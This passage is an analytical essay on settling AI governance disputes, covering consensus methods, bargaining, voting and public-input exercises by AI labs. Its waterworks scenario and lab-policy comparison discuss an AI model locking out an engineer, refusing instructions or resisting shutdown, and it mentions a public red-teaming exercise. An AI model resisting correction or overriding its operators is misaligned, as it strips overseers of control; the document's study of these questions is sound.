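Statements that everyone accepts may be popular because they leave out whatever people disagree about. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, calls the result "illusions of consensus". Her main example is a 2018 Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, on how to improve the town. Polis's developers later gave Claude the residents' comments and asked it to write statements likely to get wide agreement. One of the six it wrote was "we all want a safe, supportive, and thriving community", and none mentioned a particular street, company or official.

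The most popular statements written by residents were much sharper. Residents agreed by 143 votes to 4 that "too many developers who benefit financially are calling the shots", and by 509 to 23 that officials with connections to a project should not vote on it. They also complained about traffic on a particular road and the price of cable television.

So a statement can have very wide support and still be specific. Claude's statements were probably vague partly because it wrote them from its own summary of the comments, which had dropped most of the details. The developers never tested its statements on residents, and the experiment used a model from 2023. A current model with access to the original comments might do much better.

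But the residents aimed their sharpest statements at developers, cable companies and officials, who were at most a small share of the voters. People agree more easily that a party should give something up when that party isn't taking part, as the scammers weren't in Taiwan. In a dispute about AI, the labs and their critics would both vote on the statements. The result might look like this, using made-up figures.

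| Statement | Agreement among those who want to launch | Agreement among those who want to wait | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should benefit everyone | 98% | 97% | 0.95 |
| Nobody should launch without outside tests | 70% | 90% | 0.63 |
| A 20 percent risk of extinction is acceptable | 60% | 5% | 0.03 |

The formula ranks the emptiest statement first. The second is more useful, because it rules out an immediate launch and most people on both sides accept it. The third has almost no chance of appearing in a list of agreed statements, but the convener can learn the most about the dispute from it. Polis records such splits, so the criticism that it avoids conflict applies more to organisers who publish only the top of the list than to the software.

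Blair and colleagues suggest that human moderators or a language model could give platitudes less weight. Someone would then have to decide what counts as a platitude, and a lab might call "humans should stay in control" one when its critics would not. The organisers could instead ask each side separately to name a policy that the statement would forbid. The statement is empty if neither side can name one, and if they name different policies, they have agreed only on the wording.

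## Reaching terms without agreeing on ends

A deliberation has to end in terms that the parties can follow, even if they still want different things. They can reach such terms in four main ways.

- The parties adopt the same rule for different reasons. This suits urgent decisions on which they already favour similar action.
- They trade across issues, so that each gives way on what matters less to it. They need at least two issues, and they must care about them to different degrees.
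- They vote. This suits a choice that binds everyone, provided that the parties accept who may vote.
- Each community follows its own rules. This works when one community's choice has little effect on the others.

### The same rule for different reasons

Judges often agree on who should win a case without sharing a theory of justice. Sunstein (1995) explains in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that they settle on the result and a fairly narrow reason for it. When they disagree about a principle, they turn to something more specific. Sunstein thinks this contributes to social stability and lets people with deep differences show each other respect.

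People can also agree on an abstract phrase and leave the details open. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) gives freedom of speech and equality under the law as examples, and considers such agreements crucial to writing a constitution. AI policy already has plenty of abstract principles, so agreement on specific rules is usually more useful.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They want researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about much more advanced AI. They recommend an incompletely theorized agreement when action is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon. They suggest such agreements on norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on hidden attempts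 to steer people's behaviour. The joint statement of November 2025 did something similar for people with different forecasts.

The case for cooperation rests partly on history. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited such systems. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have missed a chance to influence policy. A few selected cases can't show that unity caused the different outcomes, but politicians have an easy reason to ignore experts who are divided.

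These agreements can break down when a new case exposes the different reasons behind them. Suppose two groups support a ban on AI systems that use personal data to tailor political messages to each voter. One group objects because such messages often mislead people. The other fears that a government could use the technology to keep its values in place forever. Then a health agency asks to use AI to send smokers accurate, clearly labelled messages tailored to each person. The first group would allow this because it sees no deception, but the second would extend the ban because it sees a government learning to steer its citizens.

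A convener can look for these breaks before anyone signs, for example by writing down ten cases that could plausibly come up in the next two years and asking each party privately how the rule applies in each one. Where the answers differ, the parties can add an exception or choose somebody to decide, without having to resolve the argument about reasons.

Stix and Maas warn of two other problems. Agreeing too early may end a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. Parties may also agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, when they need something like a certification scheme with named safety tests.

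### Overlapping consensus and modus vivendi

The philosopher John Rawls described a deeper kind of agreement, an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions or moral outlooks support the same principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. He contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only because breaking it would leave that side worse off. His example was sixteenth-century Europe, where Catholics and Protestants might tolerate each other, but either side would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough.

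| | What the parties share | Why each party complies | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompletely theorized agreement | A specific rule | It has its own reasons, often unstated | A case where those reasons conflict |
| Overlapping consensus | Principles of justice | Its moral outlook supports them | A change in that outlook |
| Modus vivendi | A set of terms | It would lose by breaking them | A shift in power |

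A lab might accept outside testing only because it fears that parliament will otherwise ban its models. If an election removes that threat, the lab has no reason to continue. A lab that thinks the public has a right to independent tests would continue anyway. The convener can ask each party whether it would still comply if it were strong enough to refuse, although a party planning to break the agreement is unlikely to admit it.

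A modus vivendi can still last a long time. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt* that societies don't need shared values to be stable. People obey laws they dislike because they accept the procedure, benefit from the system or fear the penalty. One example they give is the desegregation of American schools, which the federal government enforced against people who still opposed it. But this enforcement required a government much stronger than its opponents. In AI, power can shift with each new model, so a truce needs a penalty that would still work if one side gained an advantage.

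### Trading across issues

Parties with different ends can both gain from a deal if they care most about different issues. Suppose a lab and a public panel are negotiating over whether the lab must wait before it uses a new model in its own research, and whether outsiders may amend the lab's behaviour document. Each side divides 100 points between the two questions.

The lab gives 70 points to having no waiting period and 30 to sole control of the document. The panel gives 30 points to the waiting period and 70 to outside amendment.

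| Deal | Lab | Panel | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| No waiting period, lab controls the document | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting period, lab controls the document | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Split both issues down the middle | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| No waiting period, outsiders can amend | 70 | 70 | 4,900 |

Trading the two issues gives each side 20 points more than splitting both. The last column is based on mathematician John Nash's 1950 proposal that bargainers should choose the deal with the highest product of their gains. A party's gain is what it gets from a deal minus what it would have without one, which is set at zero in this table.

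Multiplying the scores avoids the need to decide how much a lab's point should count compared with a panel's. If the lab used points half the size, its scores and every product would double, but the deals would stay in the same order. Nash proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions.

1. The parties don't leave any shared gain unused.
2. Parties in identical positions gain equally.
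3. The units don't matter.
4. Removing a deal that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result.

At least one side often still gets something without a deal. A lab that walks away can usually skip the wait and keep control of its document, which is worth 100 points to it. It will trade only if the panel has some leverage. If there is an even chance that parliament would otherwise impose both of the panel's demands, no deal is worth 50 points to each side, and the trade gives each of them 20 more.

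If that chance is only 20 percent, no deal is worth 80 points to the lab and 20 to the panel, so the lab would reject the 70–70 trade. The Nash product is then highest if there is no waiting period and the lab keeps slightly more than half the control over its document. The lab gets about 86 points and the panel 33. The method finds deals that both sides prefer to no deal, but it doesn't correct an imbalance of power.

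The parties can also lie about their priorities. Suppose the lab in the original example claims to give only 40 points to avoiding the wait and 60 to the document. Under the rule, the lab would then also keep a sixth of the control over the document. The lab would get 75 points by its true priorities, while the panel would fall to 58. It is therefore safer to have the parties exchange several complete packages and say which they prefer than to ask for their points and trust the answers.

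### Values that people refuse to sell

Trading works only if each party would give up one thing for enough of another. Some people hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade for money or other material gain. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested what happens when someone offers them such a trade.

They surveyed Jewish Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal that created two states and required a painful compromise from their own side. The researchers randomly chose whether the participant saw the deal alone, with a material offer or with a symbolic concession by the other side. They ran two experiments with each sample, and the table shows one experiment per sample.

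| Participants | Compromise | Material offer | Symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 601 settlers | Israel leaves 99% of the West Bank | The US pays Israel $1 billion a year for a century | Palestinians drop their claim to a right of return |
| 535 refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The US and EU pay Palestine $1 billion a year for a century | Israel gives up its claim to a sacred right to the West Bank |
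| 719 students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays every Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel declares that it gives up its sacred right to the West Bank |

Some participants rejected any compromise on the issue, however much their people would gain. They made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees. The material offers made these people angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Even a promise of life without war or terrorism had this effect. The other participants also disliked the compromises, but material offers softened their opposition, as a bargaining model would predict.

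Symbolic concessions made the absolutists less hostile. The odds of intense anger and disgust fell by about half among students, and the odds of strong support for violence fell by three-quarters among settlers. Participants did not think these deals were any more likely to work, so the concession itself seems to have mattered to them.

This is good evidence that a bribe can backfire, because participants were randomly assigned to the offers. It is weaker evidence that symbolic concessions can end a conflict, because the deals were hypothetical and the researchers measured hostility, which can fall without anyone accepting the terms. The researchers report that students were less angry after a symbolic concession, but they found no matching drop in support for violence. *What Sustains Wars*, a later article on the same line of research, also acknowledges that groups competing for power and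 resources do a lot of ordinary calculation.

Secular values can become sacred too. In an extract in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Scott Atran, one of the researchers, reports that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability. People could come to see AI in the same way, whether they regard building it as a national right or a violation of human dignity.

Before proposing a trade, a convener should ask each party privately whether any benefit, however large, would justify giving way. If a campaign group believes that only a person may decide to kill, offering it money for hospitals in exchange for accepting autonomous weapons will probably make things worse. The panel in the earlier example might likewise see outside amendment as a matter of self-government. The lab could then acknowledge publicly that it has no right to decide alone which values its models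 should have. That would be a real concession from a company that has always claimed this right, but the panel should still insist on the power to amend, because a lab might be happy to offer the acknowledgement instead.

### Voting, and when majorities go in circles

If the parties have nothing to trade, they can vote, but majority voting can fail to produce a winner when there are three or more options. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three possible priorities for AI policy: human control (C), user welfare (W) and national advantage (A).

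| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | C | W | A |
| Group 2 | W | A | C |
| Group 3 | A | C | W |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer control to welfare, groups 1 and 2 prefer welfare to national advantage, and groups 2 and 3 prefer national advantage to control. Whichever aim wins, two-thirds of the voters would rather have one of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in the eighteenth century.

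A cycle gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes. If the groups first choose between control and welfare, control wins and then loses to national advantage. In the end, control wins if they start with welfare and national advantage, and welfare wins if they start with national advantage and control.

Suppose group 3 decides that strict control would slow the economy, while popular products would strengthen it, and changes its ranking to A-W-C. All three rankings now fit a line running from control through welfare to national advantage. Each group has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked, and they rule out cycles. The median voter's favourite beats every other option, so welfare wins by two groups to one against either rival. The groups still have three different first choices,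 but they have reached a form of meta-consensus about how the options relate.

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested whether deliberation has this effect, using nine deliberative polls in which participants ranked options on 13 issues before and after a weekend of discussion. For each issue, they found the line that fitted the most participants' rankings and calculated the share it fitted. In the example above, this share rises from two-thirds to 100 percent.

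| Public attention before the poll | Issues | Average share before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7, such as sharing tax revenue between towns | 49% | +14 points |
| Moderate | 3, all on goals for electricity supply | 31% | +12 points |
| High | 3, such as whether Australia should become a republic | 75% | −1 point |

Agreement on first choices declined on nine of the 13 issues, so participants were not simply converging on the same favourite. In a poll in New Haven, Connecticut, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half discussed tax revenue first. Each half's rankings on tax revenue moved towards a single line mostly while that half was discussing tax revenue, so the discussion probably caused the change.

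The share rose by 15 points among participants who knew the most at the end, but by only 5 among the rest. List and colleagues use this to answer the possible objection that people just copied the rankings of politicians they trusted. The difference suggests that learning helped, although the well-informed may differ in other ways. Six of the nine polls were about electricity in Texas, and Fishkin, who invented the method, was one of the researchers, so a test by other researchers on other subjects would be valuable.

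The results for the three high-profile issues matter most for AI, which now gets a lot of public attention. On those issues, the share rose by 8 points among the best-informed participants but fell by 11 among the others. The political scientist William Riker had expected discussion to produce a common line only on minor issues. List and colleagues reply that important issues often get little attention at first, which may be true of a technical question such as who should audit a model. A convener should expect less from discussion when a dispute has been in the news for years.

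To reach single-peaked preferences by deliberating, people need to agree on what the line represents and where each option belongs on it, and then rank the options by distance from their own favorite. Parties with different ends may refuse at any of these steps. Group 3's original ranking makes sense if it thinks control over AI is itself a source of national strength. Further discussion might confirm that view, and a facilitator who wants a neat line could end up pushing people to accept one.

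Some researchers think cycles are rare in practice, but the parties can easily check for one by collecting full rankings instead of first choices. They should agree before the vote on what to do if a cycle appears, such as holding a run-off under a fixed rule, because once they have seen the rankings, they will know which rule helps whom.

### Separate rules for separate communities

Sometimes the parties don't need a single policy. Leibo and colleagues, mostly Google DeepMind employees writing in a personal capacity, object to the idea that reasonable people would eventually agree on one set of values for AI. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, with institutions stitching together communities that have different norms. Under their proposal, communities would shape the AI systems they use within wider social limits. Several levels of authority, from users to regulators, would share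 the decisions, and the company that makes the underlying model would maintain basic safety rules.

An earlier paper, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024), gives some easy cases. An assistant for writing fantasy games should be able to describe violence that would be out of place in a kindergarten. A religious school and a secular one could use the same model with different rules about how it discusses faith. Neither school has to persuade the other, and each can learn from the other's experience.

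Letting each country set its own rules fails when harm crosses borders. Suppose ten countries allow a kind of AI research that, in each country, has an independent 2 percent chance per year of causing a worldwide catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent a year. If one country bans the research, its citizens gain little protection, because they still face a risk of about 17 percent a year from the other nine.

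The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that firms can also move to wherever the rules are weakest. Compensation is difficult too, because liability laws for AI damage mostly apply only within national borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) considers remedies such as shared compensation funds, but notes that an AI arms race makes them harder to set up. A fund would also be useless after a catastrophe that left no one alive to compensate.

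Leibo and colleagues recognise much of this problem. They note that communities often impose their norms on outsiders, as when a social media platform applies its content rules to billions of people. They also warn that some actors will benefit from others' safety efforts without contributing. They propose combining local rules with shared institutions that can monitor and punish. But somebody has to decide what the shared rules cover, and that decision can reopen the dispute over ends. For example, one community may consider a rule basic to safety while another considers it an unacceptable limit on research.

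The parties can narrow that dispute by sorting decisions according to who bears the harm. Each community can set the tone of its own chatbots, but rules against releasing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon have to cover everyone who could release one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that countries don't need identical regulations, but do need to watch for gaps between them. For example, one country could license labs and another could make them carry insurance, as long as both required the same dangerous-capability tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists several drawbacks of common rules: slow negotiations, less room for experiment and limits on national sovereignty. These are good reasons to keep the number of common rules small.

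### Review dates and recorded dissent

Any of these settlements can go wrong as AI changes, so the terms should include a date for reviewing them. Unlike an expiry date, a review date leaves the terms in force unless the parties change them. Since a new model can make the terms outdated before a yearly review, the parties should also name events that trigger an early one, such as a serious incident or a model that passes an agreed capability threshold.

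A trade especially needs this protection when one side benefits first. In the earlier example, the lab can skip the waiting period on the first day, while the panel's first amendment might take a year. The lab then has little reason to cooperate. The parties could instead let the lab skip the wait for one model at a time, and only while it is applying the amendments the panel has adopted.

A review should also test whether AI systems follow the terms. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine frontier models on three simulated dilemmas. In one, the model was monitoring a chemical leak and had to choose between stopping it immediately and obeying an instruction to wait for legal review. Rewording a dilemma without changing any relevant fact changed how often a model chose a given action by up to 99 percentage points. No model behaved consistently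 across all three dilemmas. Although these were scripted, single decisions, parties who have negotiated the wording of a behaviour document should check what the model does when a user phrases the same situation differently.

Anyone who objects to the settlement should be able to attach a dissent. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) concludes from its case studies that pluralism is stronger when disagreement stays visible and institutions can revise their decisions. A useful dissent identifies the term it rejects and separates predictions from values. For example, a panel member might write that skipping the wait will lead to a security failure within a year, and that no company should have this choice even if nothing goes wrong. Reviewers can check the prediction, but the objection of principle doesn't depend on what they find, so the member should not have to prove it again to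 keep it on the record.

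## Disputes between AI labs and the public

Review dates and recorded dissents help only if somebody can hold the parties to what they agreed. That is difficult in a dispute between an AI lab and the public, because the lab owns the system, writes the document that sets out how it should behave, chooses which questions to ask the public, and can ignore the answers.

A customer who dislikes how a model behaves can switch to another company's, but other people have less choice. If an employer uses a model to screen job applicants, the applicants have to accept the behaviour the lab chose. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) argues that the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision affects outsiders, they can't easily opt out, and the stakes justify the cost of the process. A chatbot's tone rarely meets these conditions,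 but they probably are met by a rule on what a model does when it disagrees with its operators.

### What labs have tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit research group, used Polis to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the popular statements and trained a research model on them. The exercise is known as Collective Constitutional AI.

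The public's constitution shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's and put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well in language and maths. Anthropic later used one of the public's principles, on accessibility for people with disabilities, in training a model that it released.

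In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to build prototypes of democratic processes for deciding how AI should behave. The grants paid for research on methods, and none of the prototypes had any authority over OpenAI's models. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote that it wanted much broader public input on its Model Spec, and that August it published survey results in *Collective alignment* (2025).

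About 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their rankings. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

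OpenAI then looked for changes to the Spec that would narrow these gaps. A reasoning model proposed some, and a researcher who had read the responses proposed others. The researcher could infer from one conversation that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and set the rest aside as impractical or wrong in principle.

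The 80 percent figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. The ranking model was OpenAI's own, and the company concedes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Participants compared answers to requests that OpenAI had selected, but never reviewed the Spec or the final proposals. They could therefore object to an answer about conspiracy theories, but not to OpenAI's right to write the rules. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its chain of command, so the public has the least influence over the rules that matter most in a dispute about purpose.

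Meta has run deliberative polls, which it calls Community Forums, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. In a 2023 forum, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave. Most accepted chatbots that act like humans, as long as users know they are talking to AI. In 2025 the Stanford lab organised a forum on AI agents for several companies, including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Sharing a forum makes it harder for one company to slant the questions in its favour, but it doesn't stop the companies from leaving out questions they would all rather avoid.

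Anthropic consulted experts on its January 2026 constitution, whereas Microsoft let anyone comment on its draft code in September 2026. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the company had not yet used the draft in training and planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year, to guide its models from 2027. People could therefore object before the code shaped any model, and could challenge its basic principle as well as particular answers. But open consultations mostly attract people who already follow the subject, so the comments are a poor guide to what the wider public thinks.

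### How binding the exercises were

Ovadya and colleagues devised the Democracy Levels, a scale for how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They illustrate it with rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

| Level | What the public process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company writes them alone |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel makes recommendations, and the company interprets them as it likes |
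| L2 | Writes the decision | The panel's rules take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The panel's rules take effect if they are feasible and legal |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions whenever an agreed event occurs | A new panel starts automatically, for example before the company deploys a certain kind of model |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | Public bodies that check one another control the whole procedure |

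Ovadya and colleagues rate Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums as L1. By the same definitions, OpenAI's survey, the forum for several companies and Microsoft's consultation are also L1. OpenAI's grants are L0, because OpenAI didn't use them to put any decision about its models to the public.

Anthropic could have reached L2 with the same vote by announcing beforehand how it would merge and reword statements, and on what grounds it could reject them. A binding promise to adopt the result would have made the exercise L3.

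The scale measures how much power a company gives up, not who receives it. Ovadya and colleagues give an L4 rating to the binding decisions that Meta's Oversight Board makes about individual posts, but Meta did not design the board to represent the public. A company can also bind itself to a bad decision by a badly informed panel. The framework therefore includes a separate assessment of the process, including whether participants were representative and well informed, whether the company can legally commit itself, and whether outsiders can check that it has kept its word. Two of the framework's authors work at Meta, but they do not rate its forums highly.

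### Participation for show

Critics suspect that labs hold public deliberations mainly to look accountable. *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech by Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, who made three complaints. The labs set the agenda and often leave out key questions. The results don't bind the labs. The exercises fall short of established standards, for example by meeting only online or screening out people who know little about AI. Chwalisz also asked whether a process can ever provide real oversight of the organisation that commissioned it.

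The exercises have had some effect. Anthropic trained a released model on one of the public's principles, and OpenAI promised several changes to its Spec. But the companies chose which suggestions to take, so these changes don't show that the public could have secured a change a company opposed. OpenAI describes its public feedback as helping to keep humanity in control of how AI behaviour is shaped, which is a strong claim for a process at L1.

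Before public participation begins, a convener can test whether it is just for show by asking the lab to write down which results would make it change which sentences, and to give that statement to someone outside the company. If the lab can't name any such result, it is not using the exercise to make the decision. Chwalisz regards the labs' experiments as useful building blocks.

A lab can defend keeping the final say in three ways.

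OpenAI points out that survey participants judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as the use of a permissive rule for mass political persuasion. This is a fair criticism of the survey, but a better process could explain those effects to participants. The lab's expertise helps to predict what a rule will do, but it doesn't determine how much to value free expression compared with protection from manipulation.

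Public deliberation can be too slow for AI labs, which release new models every few months, because a good panel can take that long to organise. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes can become much faster if people invest in them. The need for speed also depends on the decision. A lab may have to fix a dangerous fault overnight, but the principle that people should be able to shut a model down doesn't need a new debate for every release.

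**Liability.** If a model harms somebody, the victim will sue the company, not the panel. Directors also have legal duties to the company. This is a good reason to let a lab veto a rule that would break the law or create a serious danger, but not to give it an unlimited veto, since it can state those grounds in advance and show that they apply.

Some people would rather leave these decisions entirely to governments. Ovadya and colleagues agree that regulation is crucial, but argue that companies know their systems better, can act sooner and operate across borders. A process backed by law could combine the advantages of both approaches. The legal backing matters because labs have little reason to give up power voluntarily.

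### What the documents say about human control

Labs have published detailed answers to whether a model should accept human control even when it judges an instruction wrong, so this question is a good case to work through.

Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft will accept less than the maximum capability to keep humans in control. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the goal as AI that works "within limits" and tends to specialise in particular problems.

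*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists the main rules in the company's draft code. Models may not resist correction, modification or shutdown by authorised people, or expand their goals beyond what operators asked for. Any AI system a model delegates work to must also obey shutdown instructions. But users and operators cannot override the draft's red lines, such as the ban on helping with a cyberattack, so a model must refuse an order to attack a bank.

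Obeying instructions is separate from accepting correction or shutdown, and the three companies' documents are fairly similar on both.

| | Microsoft's draft | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model refuse an instruction? | It must, if the instruction crosses a red line | Yes, openly, as a "conscientious objector" | It must, if the instruction conflicts with a higher-ranking rule |
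| Can it resist correction or shutdown? | No | No | No |
| Main reason | People matter more than AI | Nobody can yet verify that a model's values are good | Models should not pursue goals of their own |
| Would proof of good values remove that reason? | No | Largely | No |

Anthropic spells out the consequences most fully. If Anthropic's official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping, but even then it should not deceive anyone, sabotage the work or resist shutdown. For now, Anthropic also wants Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. It expects to give its models more autonomy as trust in them grows, while Microsoft's principle has no provision for this.

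### Working through a dispute about human control

Suppose a city uses an AI model to run its waterworks at night. The model concludes from sensor readings that the water is contaminated, but the engineer on duty thinks the sensors are faulty and tells it to keep pumping. The model could obey, refuse and hand the controls to the engineer, or shut off the water and lock the engineer out. All three companies' documents forbid the last option.

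The lab that built the model has drafted a rule requiring the model to obey authorised people unless they cross one of a list of red lines. The list does not include contaminated water. Health campaigners argue that no model should follow an order that it expects to make people ill. A residents' group objects that the lab and its customer alone decide who counts as authorised.

The convener of a deliberation between an AI lab and the public should be someone the lab doesn't pay and can't dismiss. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers a partial precedent. Independent experts prepared the first draft after the EU's AI Office appointed them to chair four working groups, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). The AI Office's criteria for choosing them included having no financial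 interests, according to its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). An initial consultation received 427 submissions, and surveys on the first two drafts received 354 and 336.

Independent drafters did not end suspicion. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of allowing last-minute removals of transparency measures and complained that the final code had weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risk. In the waterworks case, the AI Office could appoint a chair under the same rule on financial interests and pay for the process from public funds. The chair would control the final text and publish every change requested after the panel's vote, with the requester's name.

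**Diagnosing the dispute.** The chair asks each party how often the model would have to be right, when it disagrees with an engineer, before it should act on its own judgement. Suppose that pumping contaminated water would make 40 people ill, and that needlessly cutting off clean water would make 10 people ill. If p is the chance that the model is right, obeying causes 40p illnesses on average and cutting off the water causes 10(1 − p). Cutting it off is better whenever

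40p > 10(1 − p),

which holds if p is above 20 percent.

Campaigners who care only about illness should therefore accept an obedient model if the model is right just one time in ten. The lab might reply that the calculation leaves out the risk of a shared fault. If 1,000 waterworks use the same model, one fault could cut off the water in all of them at once, while a tired engineer can make a mistake in only one. This is still a factual argument, and it would justify a higher threshold for letting the model act. But if the lab wouldn't let the model act even if it were always right and never failed in this way, the lab is defending human control as an end in itself.

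The residents' answer does not depend on p. They may want the model to accept human control and still object to the company choosing which humans have it. A survey like OpenAI's, which asks people to compare a model's answers, could easily miss this objection. The chair therefore asks the panel both what a model should do when it judges an authorised instruction to be wrong and who should decide which people are authorised.

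To test the facts, the lab and the campaigners set up an adversarial collaboration. They run the model through 500 simulated night shifts, some with contaminated water and some with faulty sensors. Water engineers with no ties to either side score its decisions. The scores give them an estimate of p, although a simulation may be easier than a real emergency.

Members of the public can separately check whether the model accepts shutdown. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 American exercise in which participants tried to make three AI systems break their rules, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful advice about food. Any adult living in the United States could take part, and 457 people enrolled. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise with a government institute, so the companies did not have to judge their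 own models. A test of shutdown would need new scenarios, and the lab would have to provide access to the model.

**Holding the panel.** A citizens' panel meets after the tests so that its members can use the results. They hear from the lab, the campaigners, the residents and an engineer who has worked night shifts, then vote by secret ballot on specific sentences. The votes might look like this (the figures are made up).

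| Proposed sentence | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| The model must never stop an authorised person from correcting it or shutting it down. | 88% |
| The model may refuse an instruction that it expects to cause serious harm, if it says so at once and hands over the controls. | 71% |
| The operator must tell the health authority within an hour if it overrides such a refusal. | 79% |
| The lab and its customer alone decide who is authorised. | 22% |

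The lab could accept the first three sentences because they leave people in charge, and the campaigners could accept them because somebody outside the waterworks would learn of the danger. The fourth vote goes against the lab, and whether it has any effect depends on what the lab promised before the panel met.

### What the lab has to answer

The lab should sign its commitments before anyone knows the result. When at least two-thirds of the panel agree on a question, the lab has 60 days to add the panel's decision to its behaviour document or veto it. It may veto a decision only if the decision is illegal, technically impossible or likely to create a serious new danger, and it has to publish the evidence. The chair can reject a veto that doesn't meet these conditions. This would make the process L2. The rule on shutdown, which the lab already supports, could go straight to L3, perhaps for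 two years. Ovadya and colleagues note that a binding decision can have a time limit or lapse when a model passes a particular benchmark.

In the example, 78 percent of the panel rejected the sentence on who decides. The lab can't veto that result just because it wants to keep the power. It might agree that a public regulator must approve the list of authorised people at each waterworks.

A lab may well refuse to sign such commitments. The city has some leverage, because it can make them a condition of its contract, and several cities together would have more. Legislation would give the public even more leverage. A convener with neither a contract nor legislation to rely on should describe the exercise as consultation.

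The parties also define failure in advance. The process has failed if any of these things happens.

- The lab misses the deadline or vetoes a decision on a ground that is not on the list.
- Six months after the lab adopts a rule, outside testers find that the model does not follow it.
- The lab changes an adopted sentence before the review date without going back to the panel.
- The campaigners or the residents leave because the process excluded their main objection.

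If the deliberation fails, the chair publishes the reason, the lab may no longer cite the panel as evidence of public support, and the city can end the contract. Neither a split vote nor a result the lab dislikes counts as failure. Panel members in the minority also record their dissent. For example, some might still believe that a model that is nearly always right should cut off the water, whatever the engineer says.

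### Which methods suit this setting

Citizens' panels suit disputes between labs and the public if the lab has to respond to the panel. Panel members can vote on specific sentences in the lab's behaviour document. Agreeing on rules without agreeing on the reasons for them also works well, because a model can follow a rule whatever each party's reason for supporting it. Adversarial collaboration is useful for questions about how a model behaves, but it requires access that only the lab can give.

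A panel stops meeting after it reports, while the lab keeps editing its document and training new models. A permanent, funded opposition could watch for changes between reviews and ask for the panel to meet again.

Surveys and Polis are good for finding objections that the parties have missed. They are less suitable for making the decision, because the results depend so much on who writes the questions and summarises the answers. For the same reason, a lab should not provide the AI that mediates a debate about its own conduct. Red teams are useful for improving a lab's plan, but not for challenging the lab's authority.

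Private dialogue like the Boston activists' might improve relations between a lab's staff and its critics, but it is a poor way to settle what a model should do, because it doesn't oblige the lab to change anything. Trading concessions across issues becomes useful once a law or a large contract gives the public some leverage.

Different groups can have different rules for much of what a chatbot says, but not for whether it lets its operators shut it down. A customer who chose a model that resists its operators would be taking that risk on behalf of everyone the model could harm.

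## Disputes between states

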